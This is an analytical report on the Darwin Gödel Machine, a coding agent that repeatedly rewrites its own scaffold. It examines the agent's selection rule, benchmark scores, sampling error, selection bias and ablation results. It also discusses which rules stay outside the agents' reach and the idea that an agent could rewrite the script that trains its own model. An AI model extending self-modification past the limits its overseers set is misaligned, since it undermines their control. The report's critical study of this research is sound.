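# The Darwin Gödel Machine's results and ablations on SWE-bench and Polyglot

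## The system and its test setup

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the versions that still work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that over 80 rewrites, the best version's share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another benchmark.

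The five authors work at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. They released the paper in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026.

A foundation model is a large pretrained language model, such as Anthropic's Claude. On its own, it only takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug in a real software project, it needs ordinary code that gives it the task, lets it open files and run commands, and returns the results. This code (the prompts, tools and workflow) is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up a coding agent. The DGM changes only the scaffold and keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, fixed throughout.

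Changes to the scaffold alone can move a model's score by tens of points. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. The DGM is unusual in that a program searched for such changes, and the program making each change was itself a product of earlier ones.

The DGM is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the rewrite is an improvement. The DGM instead makes the change first and then tests the changed agent on benchmark tasks. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, calls the proof requirement impractical, and an example in the paper shows why. Even a tool for running tests, which seems an obvious improvement for a coding agent,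 may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task.

### One iteration

A run begins with an archive containing only the base agent, which is written by humans. Each iteration adds at most one more agent.

The DGM first picks a parent from the archive by weighted random selection. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model separate from the coding agent, then makes a diagnosis from the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. The record contains the log of the attempt, the original problem statement, the parent's patch (its set of edits to the code) and the test results. It also contains the benchmark's private tests, which matters when judging how far to trust the scores. The DGM prompts o1 for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability, with nothing specific to the repository or issue.

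o1 answers in a fixed format. It summarises what the agent tried, lists possible improvements and picks one of them. It then suggests how to build the chosen feature, and finally writes the whole thing up as a GitHub issue, the sort of ticket from which a software engineer could start work. Only the implementation suggestion and the write-up go on to the parent.

The parent implements the feature as it would in any other coding task, except that the repository is its own source code. The edited code is the child, which the DGM then scores on benchmark tasks. If the child compiles and can still edit a codebase, the DGM adds it to the archive, where it may later become a parent. Otherwise, the DGM discards it.

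The child does not have to beat its parent, so the test is a looser substitute for the proof than the name might suggest. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it has the proof, whereas a mediocre score in the DGM only lowers the odds that an agent will have children. Zhang and colleagues deliberately allow this because they want the archive to hold what they call stepping stones, versions that are no better than their parents but may have better descendants. The "Darwin" in the name refers to this approach.

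The agents' self-improvement also depends on another model for diagnosis. The main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs and proposing its own next feature, but the appendix assigns that work to o1. The authors say that nothing fundamental prevents an agent from doing its own diagnosis, and that they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time. An agent in these experiments could therefore become better at carrying out a proposal but not at choosing one. The prompt to o1 also contains a fair amount of human advice, including instructions to keep tools general enough for any repository, to modify an existing tool where that would do, and not to build workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, since the agent already picks tools well.

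The diagnosis prompt also stays fixed through a run, as do the rules for choosing parents and for admitting children to the archive. Those rules lie outside the code that an agent may edit, and the authors leave it to future work to make them editable. In the paper's code repository, `coding_agent.py` holds the main implementation of the initial agent, and a separate file, `DGM_outer.py`, runs the loop around it. The authors note that an agent that can write any Python program could in principle rewrite the script that trains its own foundation model, but they did not attempt this because training such models takes so much computing power.

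### How the DGM draws a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight, which is the product of two terms:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

The first term is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the agent's score, the fraction of tasks it solved, increases. Zhang and colleagues set λ, the steepness of the curve, to 10 and the midpoint to 0.5, so an agent that solves half its tasks has a first term of 0.5. The second term, which they call a novelty bonus, shrinks as an agent gains children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

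An archive might hold three agents: one that scores 20% and has no children, one that scores 40% and has no children, and one that scores 50% but already has four.

| Score | Working children | Sigmoid term | Novelty bonus | Weight | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |

The best agent's four children cut its selection weight to a fifth, so another agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent in this example. With no children, the best agent would have been chosen in about 61% of draws.

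The paper describes selection as roughly proportional to performance. For the scores that matter in these experiments the curve is in fact a good deal steeper than that: going from 20% to 40% doubles the score and multiplies the weight by 5.7. On the other side, the novelty bonus can undo a large lead if it has enough time. An agent at 50% needs ten working children before its weight falls below that of a childless agent at 20%. No agent's weight ever reaches zero, and even one that solved no tasks would keep a weight of about 0.007. (The formula excludes agents with perfect scores, a case that never came near to arising.)

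The DGM draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot so that modifications can run in parallel. It draws with replacement, so one agent can be the parent of two children in the same batch. On both benchmarks it runs for 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent.

### The base agent and the models

The base agent has two tools, a Bash tool and an editor. The Bash tool runs commands in a Linux shell. It has no internet access but can install common packages from a local mirror. The editor can list a directory, create a file, and show or overwrite a whole file, but not part of one. To change one line of a 2,000-line file with the editor, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again. The model can still view part of a file through the Bash tool, whose description includes instructions for printing a chosen range of lines.

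The agent has no further workflow. It receives one prompt with the location of the repository, the problem statement and the testing framework, and the foundation model then decides at each step which tool to use. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. That seems reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes the starting score a poor guide to what the same model could do with a good hand-written scaffold.

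In both experiments, agents modify themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a foundation model Anthropic released in October 2024. They use the same model to solve SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3-mini to solve Polyglot tasks. The authors chose Claude for SWE-bench, which they considered the harder benchmark, because it was stronger at coding. They chose o3-mini for Polyglot because of its speed and to avoid Claude's rate limits. They ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output random enough that the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

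The DGM tests its agents on coding benchmarks because modifying an agent is itself a coding task, and it assumes that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. On SWE-bench, the same model solves the benchmark tasks and writes the next change to the scaffold. On Polyglot, o3-mini solves the tasks, and Claude then uses the same scaffold to write the next version. A change that helps o3-mini may not help Claude as much, so a good score on Polyglot is weaker evidence of good self-modification.

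### The two benchmarks

Each SWE-bench task comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It does not see the tests used to grade its work. Some of them failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and these check that the agent has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, and these check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit for the task only if its code passes all of these tests.

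One of OpenAI's examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before assigning it a value. The hidden test calls `kernS` on the same input and checks that it returns the right expression. Tasks in the original benchmark were often less fair. In another of OpenAI's examples, a test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

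To remove such cases, OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench and hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of them reported a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, by including as many of the remaining time-consuming tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random. The annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

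In this report, as in Zhang and colleagues' paper, "SWE-bench" means the Verified set. Zhang and colleagues describe all its tasks as solvable, a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which was that it had screened out the problem cases. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the set "Flawed" in its benchmark catalogue entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

Polyglot is smaller and more varied. Paul Gauthier built it to compare models inside Aider, his open-source coding assistant, after top scores on his earlier benchmark of Python exercises had passed 80%. He wanted the top models to score between about 5% and 50% on the new one. According to Aider (2024), the tasks come from Exercism, a site for practising programming, which offered 697 exercises in six languages. Seven of the leading models of late 2024 attempted all of them, and Gauthier kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved, including 66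 that none solved. This selection made the benchmark hard, at least for models of that period. The final set has 49 exercises in JavaScript, 47 in Java, 39 in Go, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust and 26 in C++.

A SWE-bench task may require edits to several files in a large project, whereas a Polyglot task mostly asks for a solution from scratch in a single file. Zhang and colleagues also included Polyglot because they thought it less likely than the much more popular SWE-bench to be in the models' training data, and because it let them compare their agents with Aider, which human developers had been testing against these problems for some time.

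Zhang and colleagues' Polyglot scores are not directly comparable with those on Aider's public leaderboard, because the leaderboard gives a model two attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails the first time sees the test errors and may fix its code, and the main score is the pass rate after the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues call this pass@2. They report pass@1, in which the agent has one attempt and never sees the results of the official tests. They consider this closer to realistic use.

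A second attempt raises scores substantially. On Aider's leaderboard, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solves 117 of the 225 exercises on the first attempt (52.0%) and 198 after the second (88.0%). OpenAI's o3, at the same effort setting, rises from 40.0% to 81.3%. Comparing the DGM's first-attempt score of 30.7% with the leaderboard's second-attempt figures therefore understates the DGM's relative performance.

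### Scoring in stages

Running every new agent on a full benchmark would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues score agents in stages and test the ones that look strong on more tasks. The tasks used for this scoring are the search tasks, and their results guide the run.

On SWE-bench, every child agent starts with 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit a codebase. A child that passes gets 50 more, for a total of 60. Relatively strong performers then get another 140, for a total of 200, because a more accurate score for them justifies the extra testing. Polyglot has only two stages, of 10 tasks and then 50.

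Agents that look more promising are tested on more tasks because scores from small samples are noisy. If an agent would solve half of all such tasks in the long run, its measured score has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. A first-stage score is therefore enough to distinguish a broken agent from a working one, but is of little use for ranking two working ones. The archive still contains agents at different stages, and the random selection of parents uses whatever score each agent has.

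The SWE-bench tasks used in the search are also much less varied than the full benchmark. The first 10 all come from Django, a web framework. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a documentation tool. Of the final 140, 22 come from the astronomy library Astropy and the rest from Django. An agent that attempted all 200 tasks therefore worked on only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters of its tasks came from Django. The Polyglot tasks cover all six languages.

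The paper's text says the DGM evaluated agents on 50 tasks in the Polyglot experiment, but the appendix lists 10 tasks and then an "additional" 50, and one exercise, the Python version of "dominoes", appears in both lists. The scores from the search itself are all even percentages, as one would expect if they were based on the 50 alone.

Because 50 tasks give only a rough estimate, Zhang and colleagues later ran the base agent and the best agent from the search on all 225 Polyglot exercises, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. They did not run a larger test for SWE-bench, so the 20.0% and 50.0% are scores on the tasks used in the search.

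## Benchmark scores before and after the search

Zhang and colleagues report three before-and-after comparisons, each on a different set of tasks.

| Task set | Tasks | Base agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, search tasks | at most 200 of 500 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30 |
| Polyglot, search tasks | 50 of 225 | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24 |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16 |

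The paper's abstract and Sakana AI's announcement both pair the first row with the third, without noting that the first covers the tasks that guided the search and the third covers a whole benchmark. The Polyglot score comparable to the 50.0% on SWE-bench is 38.0%, about seven points higher than the score on the full Polyglot benchmark.

### The tasks behind the SWE-bench scores

The paper's results give the two SWE-bench scores as percentages, 20.0% and 50.0%, without task counts. Both scores are possible at either of the two larger scoring stages, which use 60 and 200 tasks. A score of 20.0% is 12 of 60 tasks or 40 of 200, and 50.0% is 30 of 60 or 100 of 200.

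The best agent's score is more likely to be based on 200 tasks, because strong agents went on to the last stage and the paper compares this agent with a human-built one on all 200 tasks. The evidence for the base agent is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues later ran it with other foundation models on the 200 tasks, and it would be natural to compare those results with a score on the same set. Their code repository has a folder for the base agent's SWE-bench logs and scores, but its README doesn't give a task count. The calculations below assume 200 tasks for both agents and give the alternative where it matters.

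Of the 200 tasks, 153 come from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. The paper reports no run of the best agent on the other 300 tasks.

All the Sphinx tasks are among the first 60, so Sphinx makes up 42% of a 60-task score but only 12.5% of a 200-task score. An agent that is better at Sphinx tasks than at the others would therefore score higher on 60 tasks than on 200. The DGM compares 60-task scores with 200-task scores when it samples a parent.

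This composition limits how far the result generalises. Software projects differ in how they arrange files, how they run tests and what kinds of bugs they have. A change to the scaffold that suited Django would help on three quarters of the tasks, while a change that hurt performance on numerical libraries would barely lower the overall score. The instruction to o1 to propose only general features makes Django-specific features unlikely, but the search could still favour general features that happen to work best on Django.

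A narrow set of projects need not be an easy set, though. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* describes a 50-task subset whose makers matched it to the full benchmark in difficulty, so even a small sample can be fair in that respect. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1, an open-source coding agent built by people, ran on the same Claude model and solved 51.0% of the DGM's 200 tasks and 53.0% of all 500. It therefore solved 102 of the DGM's tasks and 163 of the other 300, or 54.3%, so the DGM's tasks were, if anything, slightly harder for this agent. The DGM's 50.0% score does not seem to come from an easy selection of tasks, although an agent that had evolved on Django could still do worse on other projects.

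### The climb over 80 iterations

The paper's progress graph for SWE-bench has three lines. The first shows the best score that any agent in the archive has reached so far. The second shows the average score of all agents that can still edit code. The third shows the scores along the final best agent's lineage, starting with the base agent.

The first line cannot fall, because it shows the best score so far. It would rise slowly even if the rewrites made no difference, because every new agent is another chance at a lucky score. A rise of 30 points is much too large to explain this way, but the small steps are only weak evidence that those agents were real improvements.

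In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The DGM discarded the other 39, so their scores do not lower the average line. Parent selection also raises the average over time, because agents with high scores tend to have more children, and the children inherit most of their code. Zhang and colleagues cite agent 24 as an example of a key innovation that many later agents built on.

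Two agents in the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the search continued from them and eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. The paper presents these dips as evidence for open-ended search, because a simpler method that built only on the best agent so far would have skipped both agents and the path from them to the final one.

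That reading holds only if the two agents really were worse than their parents. Even if a rewrite has no effect on an agent's ability, the child will score below its parent almost half the time by chance. The two scores may also come from different stages, with different shares of Sphinx tasks. Running each parent and child several times on the same tasks would help show whether the children were worse, but the paper reports no such test.

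The archive kept an agent that turned out to matter, whether its low score reflected a real fault or bad luck. The dips cannot show that the search needed these particular agents, since another path might have led to an equally good score. The experiment without an archive is better evidence on that question.

### How much of the gain could be chance

If an agent would solve a fraction p of tasks in the long run, its score on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of

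SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The gain is the difference between two such scores, so it contains the chance variation of both. For a base agent with score p₁ on n₁ tasks and a best agent with score p₂ on n₂ tasks, it is

SE of the gain = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

A range that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gain will contain the true gain about 95% of the time.

With 200 SWE-bench tasks for each agent, the standard error of the 30-point gain is √(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 4.5 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 39 points. If the base agent attempted only 60 tasks, the interval widens to about 18 to 42 points.

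On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain has a standard error of 3.9 points and a range of about 9 to 24 points. The estimate from the 50 search tasks is much less precise, with a standard error of 8.4 points and a range of about 7 to 41. All of these ranges are well above zero, so ordinary sampling error cannot explain the improvement on either benchmark, though it does leave the size of the improvement quite uncertain.

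The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the ranges too wide. Both agents attempted the same tasks, and a task that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. If the best agent solved all 40 of the SWE-bench tasks that the base agent solved, and 60 more, the range for the gain would shrink to about 24 to 36 points. The paper does not report how many tasks both agents solved, so the wider range is safer.

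In another respect, the SWE-bench range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of whatever the score is supposed to describe. The 200 tasks might serve as a sample of further issues from Django, Sphinx and Astropy. But they come from only those three projects, so no formula can use them to estimate how much the gain would vary across other Python projects.

### Why the best agent's score is too high

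The best agent was selected for having the highest score, so that score is a biased estimate of its ability. The calculation so far does not account for this, because it treats the agent as if it had been chosen in advance.

Suppose a search produces ten agents, each of which would solve 30% of tasks in the long run. On 50 tasks, each agent's score has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest of the ten scores will be about 40% on average. Reporting that score as the agent's ability overstates it by about ten points, even if every task was marked correctly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 200 tasks per agent, the overstatement drops to about five points.

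The base agent's score does not have this bias, because it was not selected for its score. The gain is therefore overstated by the same amount as the selected agent's score.

The bias in the DGM's results is probably smaller than in this example. All the agents attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score without giving any agent an advantage. The agents also differ in real ability, so fewer of them have a chance of ranking first. Testing the promising agents on more tasks also reduces the bias, but only partly, because an agent reaches the last 140 SWE-bench tasks by doing well on the first 60, and those 60 still count towards its final score.

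Apart from luck, a search can also inflate scores by adapting agents to its tasks. The o1 model could see the hidden tests when it diagnosed failures on the search tasks, and the DGM then favoured agents that scored better on those same tasks. An agent's improvement on them could therefore carry over only partly to other tasks. Rerunning the agent on the search tasks would reveal a lucky score but not this adaptation. Only a test on tasks that played no part in the search would reveal both kinds of overstatement.

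The full Polyglot run comes close to a test on new tasks, because the search used only 50 of its 225 exercises. The base agent solved 32 of the 225 (14.2%) and the best agent solved 69 (30.7%). On the 50 search tasks, they had earlier solved 7 and 19. If they solved the same numbers of those 50 again in the full run, the base agent solved 25 of the other 175 exercises (14.3%) and the best agent solved 50 (28.6%). That is a gain of about 14 points, compared with 24 points on the search tasks.

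The assumption may well be slightly wrong, because the models' output is random and an agent that solved 19 tasks partly through luck would probably solve fewer the second time. If the best agent solved only 16 of the 50 search tasks in the full run, it must have solved 53 of the other 175, a gain of 16 points on those. The search had also used nine of the 175, which are among the ten exercises the DGM used to check whether a new agent worked at all. That leaves 166 that it had never used.

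The best agent gained 14 points on the 175 exercises outside the search tasks, with a 95% range of about 6 to 23, so it was very probably better on those exercises too. The base agent scored almost the same on them as on the search tasks, which suggests that they were not harder in general. The best agent scored lower on them than on the search tasks, as one would expect from selection and adaptation, but this doesn't prove either. Chance could also have produced the difference between its gains on the two sets, which is about 10 points with a standard error of roughly the same size.

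There is no comparable test for SWE-bench. If the gain there shrank in the same proportion, about 18 of the 30 points would remain, but there is no strong reason to expect that. The best agent's SWE-bench score probably comes from four times as many tasks, so luck would affect it less, but those tasks come from only three projects, which may make them easier to adapt to. Running both agents on the 300 unused tasks would show directly how much of the gain remains, and would cover the nine missing projects.

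### Repeat runs

An entire search could also score well by luck, for example by finding a useful tool early and building everything else on it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot. The mean score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

If each run used the same 50 tasks, every score is a multiple of 2%, and the only three such scores with this mean and standard deviation are 38%, 42% and 42%. The headline run, at 38.0%, would then be the lowest of the three, so it does not seem to have been chosen for a favourable score.

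With only three runs, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. But all three runs ended at more than twice the base agent's score, which is good evidence that the procedure finds a substantial improvement on these tasks fairly reliably.

The winner's curse similarly inflates all three scores, because each run ended by picking the agent with the highest score on a small set of tasks. Averaging the scores does not remove this bias. A mean of 40.7% on the search tasks is compatible with a true ability of around 30% on Polyglot as a whole. Checking whether the wider gain is equally stable would require the full-benchmark score of the best agent from each run, and the paper gives only one such score.

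The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a single run of the full DGM on SWE-bench. The ranges calculated above cover chance variation in the scores of two particular agents, but not the possibility that a second search would have produced a best agent with a quite different score, such as 42% or 55%. The repeated runs on Polyglot make a very different outcome less likely, but they used a different model to solve a different kind of task.

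### Comparison with agents built by people

The base agent was deliberately simple, so the DGM could improve on it greatly and still perform worse than ordinary human-built agents. The paper therefore compares its best agents with human-built ones on the same tasks used in the search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper uses OpenHands + CodeAct v2.1 for comparison on SWE-bench. As of 16 April 2025, it was the highest-scoring open-source entry on the Verified leaderboard that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, meaning they had access to the system and could reproduce its patches. Scores without such a check are only the developers' own claims. The SWE-bench site still marks the runs that its team performed or checked directly.

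OpenHands solved 102 of the 200 tasks, and the DGM's best agent solved 100 if its score covers all 200. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* put the DGM "just behind". The standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so a one-point gap doesn't show which agent is better. Zhang and colleagues' description, "comparable", fits the evidence well.

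This is an unusually clean comparison of scaffolds because both agents used the same version of Claude. This matters because, according to a review by Epoch AI, the scaffold affects SWE-bench scores as much as the model's raw ability does. The DGM began 31 points behind a good hand-written scaffold and made up nearly all of the difference in 80 iterations, without a person writing any of the new features. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper acknowledges that the best closed-source systems scored higher, and it leaves open whether a longer run would catch up with them.

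The comparison favours the DGM in one way, because its best agent was selected for its score on these same 200 tasks. OpenHands' developers may also have tuned their agent to SWE-bench, but they had no reason to focus on this subset. OpenHands scored slightly higher on the other 300 tasks, for which the DGM's agent has no score, than on these 200.

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM's agents with Aider. The base agent started below Aider, and they write that the best agent "far surpasses" Aider. Aider's score appears as a dotted line on the progress graph, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number. Aider and the DGM's agents each had one attempt per exercise.

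Sakana AI's announcement makes the same claim about Aider using the full-benchmark score of 30.7%, but the graph compares them on the 50 search tasks, where the best agent scored 38.0%. With so few tasks, a lead over an agent scoring around 20% would have to be about 17 points for the 95% range to exclude zero. The best agent was also selected using those tasks, which gives it an advantage over Aider. A fairer comparison would use the best agent's estimated 28.6% on the other 175 exercises, more than nine points below its score in the graph. It may well be ahead of Aider on those exercises too, but probably by less than the graph shows.

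## Experiments that removed the archive or the self-modification

The full loop found agents with higher benchmark scores, but a simpler program might have done as well, for example one in which the same unchanged agent wrote all 80 rewrites. To find out which parts of the loop matter, Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. One variant had no self-modification, and another had no archive. A third kept both but always picked the best agent as the parent.

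### The variants as algorithms

The full DGM's loop comes down to a few lines:

```
archive = {base agent}
repeat until there are 80 new agents:
    parent = weighted random draw from archive      (1)
    child  = parent.modify(parent)                  (2)
    score  = result of child on the search tasks
    if child can still edit code:
        add child to archive                        (3)
```

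Here `a.modify(b)` means that agent `a` writes a change to the code of agent `b`. Each variant changes one of the numbered lines.

| Variant | Line | What the line becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-modifier | 2 | `child = base.modify(parent)` |
| No-archive | 3 | replace the archive's only agent with the child |
| Greedy | 1 | `parent` = the agent with the highest score |

In the fixed-modifier variant, the base agent writes every change to the agents' code. Suppose that, halfway through a run, an agent has a new tool for replacing single lines of a file. In the full DGM, that agent uses the tool to write its own next change. In the fixed-modifier variant, it can use the tool on benchmark tasks, but the base agent writes the change with an editor that can only overwrite whole files. The archive still grows, and better agents are still more likely to become parents. Zhang and colleagues say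 this variant replicates ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an earlier method by three of the DGM's five authors in which a fixed agent writes new agents.

The no-archive variant keeps only one agent at a time. If the agent's child can still edit code, the child replaces it. If not, the agent produces another child.

The greedy variant stores every working agent, as the full DGM does, but only the current best agent has children, so the archive does little more than record which agent is best. According to Zhang and colleagues, this replicates the approach of Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison's *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which they call the work most similar to their own. They say the main difference is the DGM's open-ended search, so the greedy variant tests the feature they consider new.

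The greedy variant seems to be a later addition. The May 2025 text describes only the fixed-modifier and no-archive variants. The revised paper adds an appendix with the greedy variant, the share of child agents that still worked in each run, and the three repeat runs on Polyglot.

### The scores

The table gives each variant's score and its gain over the base agent, which scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot search tasks.

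| Variant | SWE-bench | Gain in points | Polyglot | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 19.7 | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| Fixed-modifier | 39.0% | 19.0 | 28.0% | 14.0 |
| No-archive | 23.0% | 3.0 | 14.0% | 0.0 |

The order is the same on both benchmarks, and the gaps are similar in size. This is reassuring because the two experiments used different models on quite different tasks.

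The no-archive variant made no progress on Polyglot, where it scored 14.0%, the same as the base agent. This may be partly because a Polyglot agent had to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks before the DGM tested it on the other 50. An agent that solves 14% of tasks on average has less than a 1% chance of solving five or more out of ten. Unless the first 10 tasks are unusually easy, children only slightly better than the base agent would rarely have been tested on the other 50. The 14.0% could then be the base agent's score, with no child having been tested on all 60 tasks.

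### Losing the archive and losing selection

The no-archive variant changes only one line, but it removes both the store of older agents and selection by score, since line 1 has nothing to choose between when the archive holds a single agent. A child that drops from 30% to 10% still becomes the ancestor of every later agent, provided that it can edit files. The variant would produce much the same sequence of agents without the scores, as long as o1 still received a record of a failed task to diagnose.

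Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the poor result to keeping only the latest agent, so that a bad rewrite makes later improvements harder. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the DGM needs an archive of many agents. A much simpler fix would be to keep the child only if it scores higher than its parent.

The greedy variant comes close to that fix, and it recovers 16.7 of the 27 points the no-archive variant loses on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 it loses on Polyglot, or roughly two thirds in each case. Most of the no-archive variant's loss therefore seems to come from building on bad agents. The remaining third, about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, could come from losing open-ended search, meaning the freedom to branch from agents that are not currently the best.

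Zhang and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to stepping stones, mediocre agents that lead to good ones later. Noise in the scores could also explain it. Suppose an agent that would solve 30% of tasks in the long run gets lucky and solves 24 of 60, or 40%. The greedy variant then uses it as the parent every time until another agent scores above 40%, passing over an agent that scored 35% and would solve 35% in the long run. If the full DGM were choosing between only these two and neither had children yet, it would pick the better agent about 40% of the time. Its random selection would help here even if worse agents never made good ancestors, because the scores are too noisy to identify the best agent reliably.

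The greedy variant also removes both the novelty bonus and the randomness, so the comparison cannot show which of them helps. Two more variants would help answer this. One would apply the greedy rule to scores from repeated tests of each leading agent, which would remove much of the luck. If this variant still fell ten points short, the case for stepping stones would be stronger. The other would give every agent in the archive the same chance of becoming a parent. This would show how well a large archive performs without selection by score, the only combination the three ablations leave out.

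### Better ideas or more usable attempts

The fixed-modifier variant gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Repeated rewriting by a simple agent, with an archive and selection by score, thus achieved around 60% of the full system's improvement without any agent modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues report that the variant improved in the early iterations, but that its gains then tapered off quickly.

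The ideas about what to change came from o1, so better ideas from improved agents don't explain why the full DGM did better. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on a successor system that repeats both of the original ablations, also describes the DGM's way of generating instructions as handcrafted and fixed. An improved agent might instead break the code less often when modifying it, or write a better version of the same feature.

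There is evidence that it broke the code less often. The revised paper gives the share of new agents on SWE-bench that could still edit code:

| Variant | Share that could still edit code | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 51.3% | 41 |
| Fixed-modifier | 32.5% | 26 |
| No-archive | 32.5% | 26 |

The paper gives no such figure for the greedy variant. If each rewrite is an independent attempt, the difference of 19 percentage points has a 95% range of about 4 to 34. But a fault in one agent can make all its descendants harder to edit, so the rewrites are not independent and the true range is probably wider.

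Both versions made 80 attempts, but the full DGM had 41 working children to choose from and the fixed-modifier variant had 26. This difference may explain the whole gap in their scores. The full DGM gained 30 points and the fixed-modifier variant gained 19, which is 0.73 points per working child in both cases. The match is partly a coincidence, since easy improvements tend to come first and a search doesn't normally gain the same amount from every attempt. But the figures are no evidence that a working child of an improved modifier added more to the score than a working child of the base agent.

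The timing of the best agent's discovery also fits this. The full DGM found that agent, which scored 50.0%, some time after iteration 56, when one of the agent's ancestors appeared. At its average rate, the full DGM would have had about 29 working children by iteration 56, more than the fixed-modifier variant produced in its whole run. Measured by the number of working children, the fixed-modifier variant stopped before it reached the stage at which the full DGM found its best agent.

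Zhang and colleagues observed that different implementations of the same feature could lead to very different scores. A skilled modifier might well write the better version more often, which would raise scores without changing the number of working children. To separate this effect from that of having more working children, one could run the fixed-modifier variant until it matched the full system's 41, which would take about 126 attempts at its rate of 32.5%. If it then reached 50%, the benefit of self-modification would mainly have been fewer failed attempts. If it stayed near 39%, the quality of the changes would matter as well.

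Agents in the no-archive variant modified themselves, but their benchmark scores barely rose above the base agent's. Like the base agent in the fixed-modifier variant, they produced working children about a third of the time. In the full DGM, where the modifiers became much better coders, the share was about half. This is modest support for one of the paper's main assumptions, that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at modifying code like its own. However, the evidence comes from only three runs, and the archive may also have helped directly by letting the DGM avoid parents with messy code.

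### Sampling error in the gaps

Each gap between the full DGM and a variant has a 95% range, calculated the same way as for the main gains. The SWE-bench ranges below assume that every agent was tested on 200 tasks.

| Full DGM compared with | SWE-bench gap | 95% range | Polyglot gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-archive | 27.0 | 18 to 36 | 24.0 | 7 to 41 |
| Fixed-modifier | 11.0 | 1 to 21 | 10.0 | −8 to 28 |
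| Greedy | 10.3 | 1 to 20 | 8.0 | −11 to 27 |

Only the gap to the no-archive variant is clearly larger than sampling error on both benchmarks. The other two gaps are only just distinguishable from zero on SWE-bench and are consistent with no difference on Polyglot. The Polyglot results still add a little evidence, because their gaps are in the same direction as those on SWE-bench.

The agents were all selected for their high scores, so luck inflates every score. It probably inflates the full DGM's score slightly more than the fixed-modifier variant's, because the best of 41 agents is likely to have been luckier than the best of 26. With 200 tasks per agent, this difference in luck would account for less than one point of the 11-point gap.

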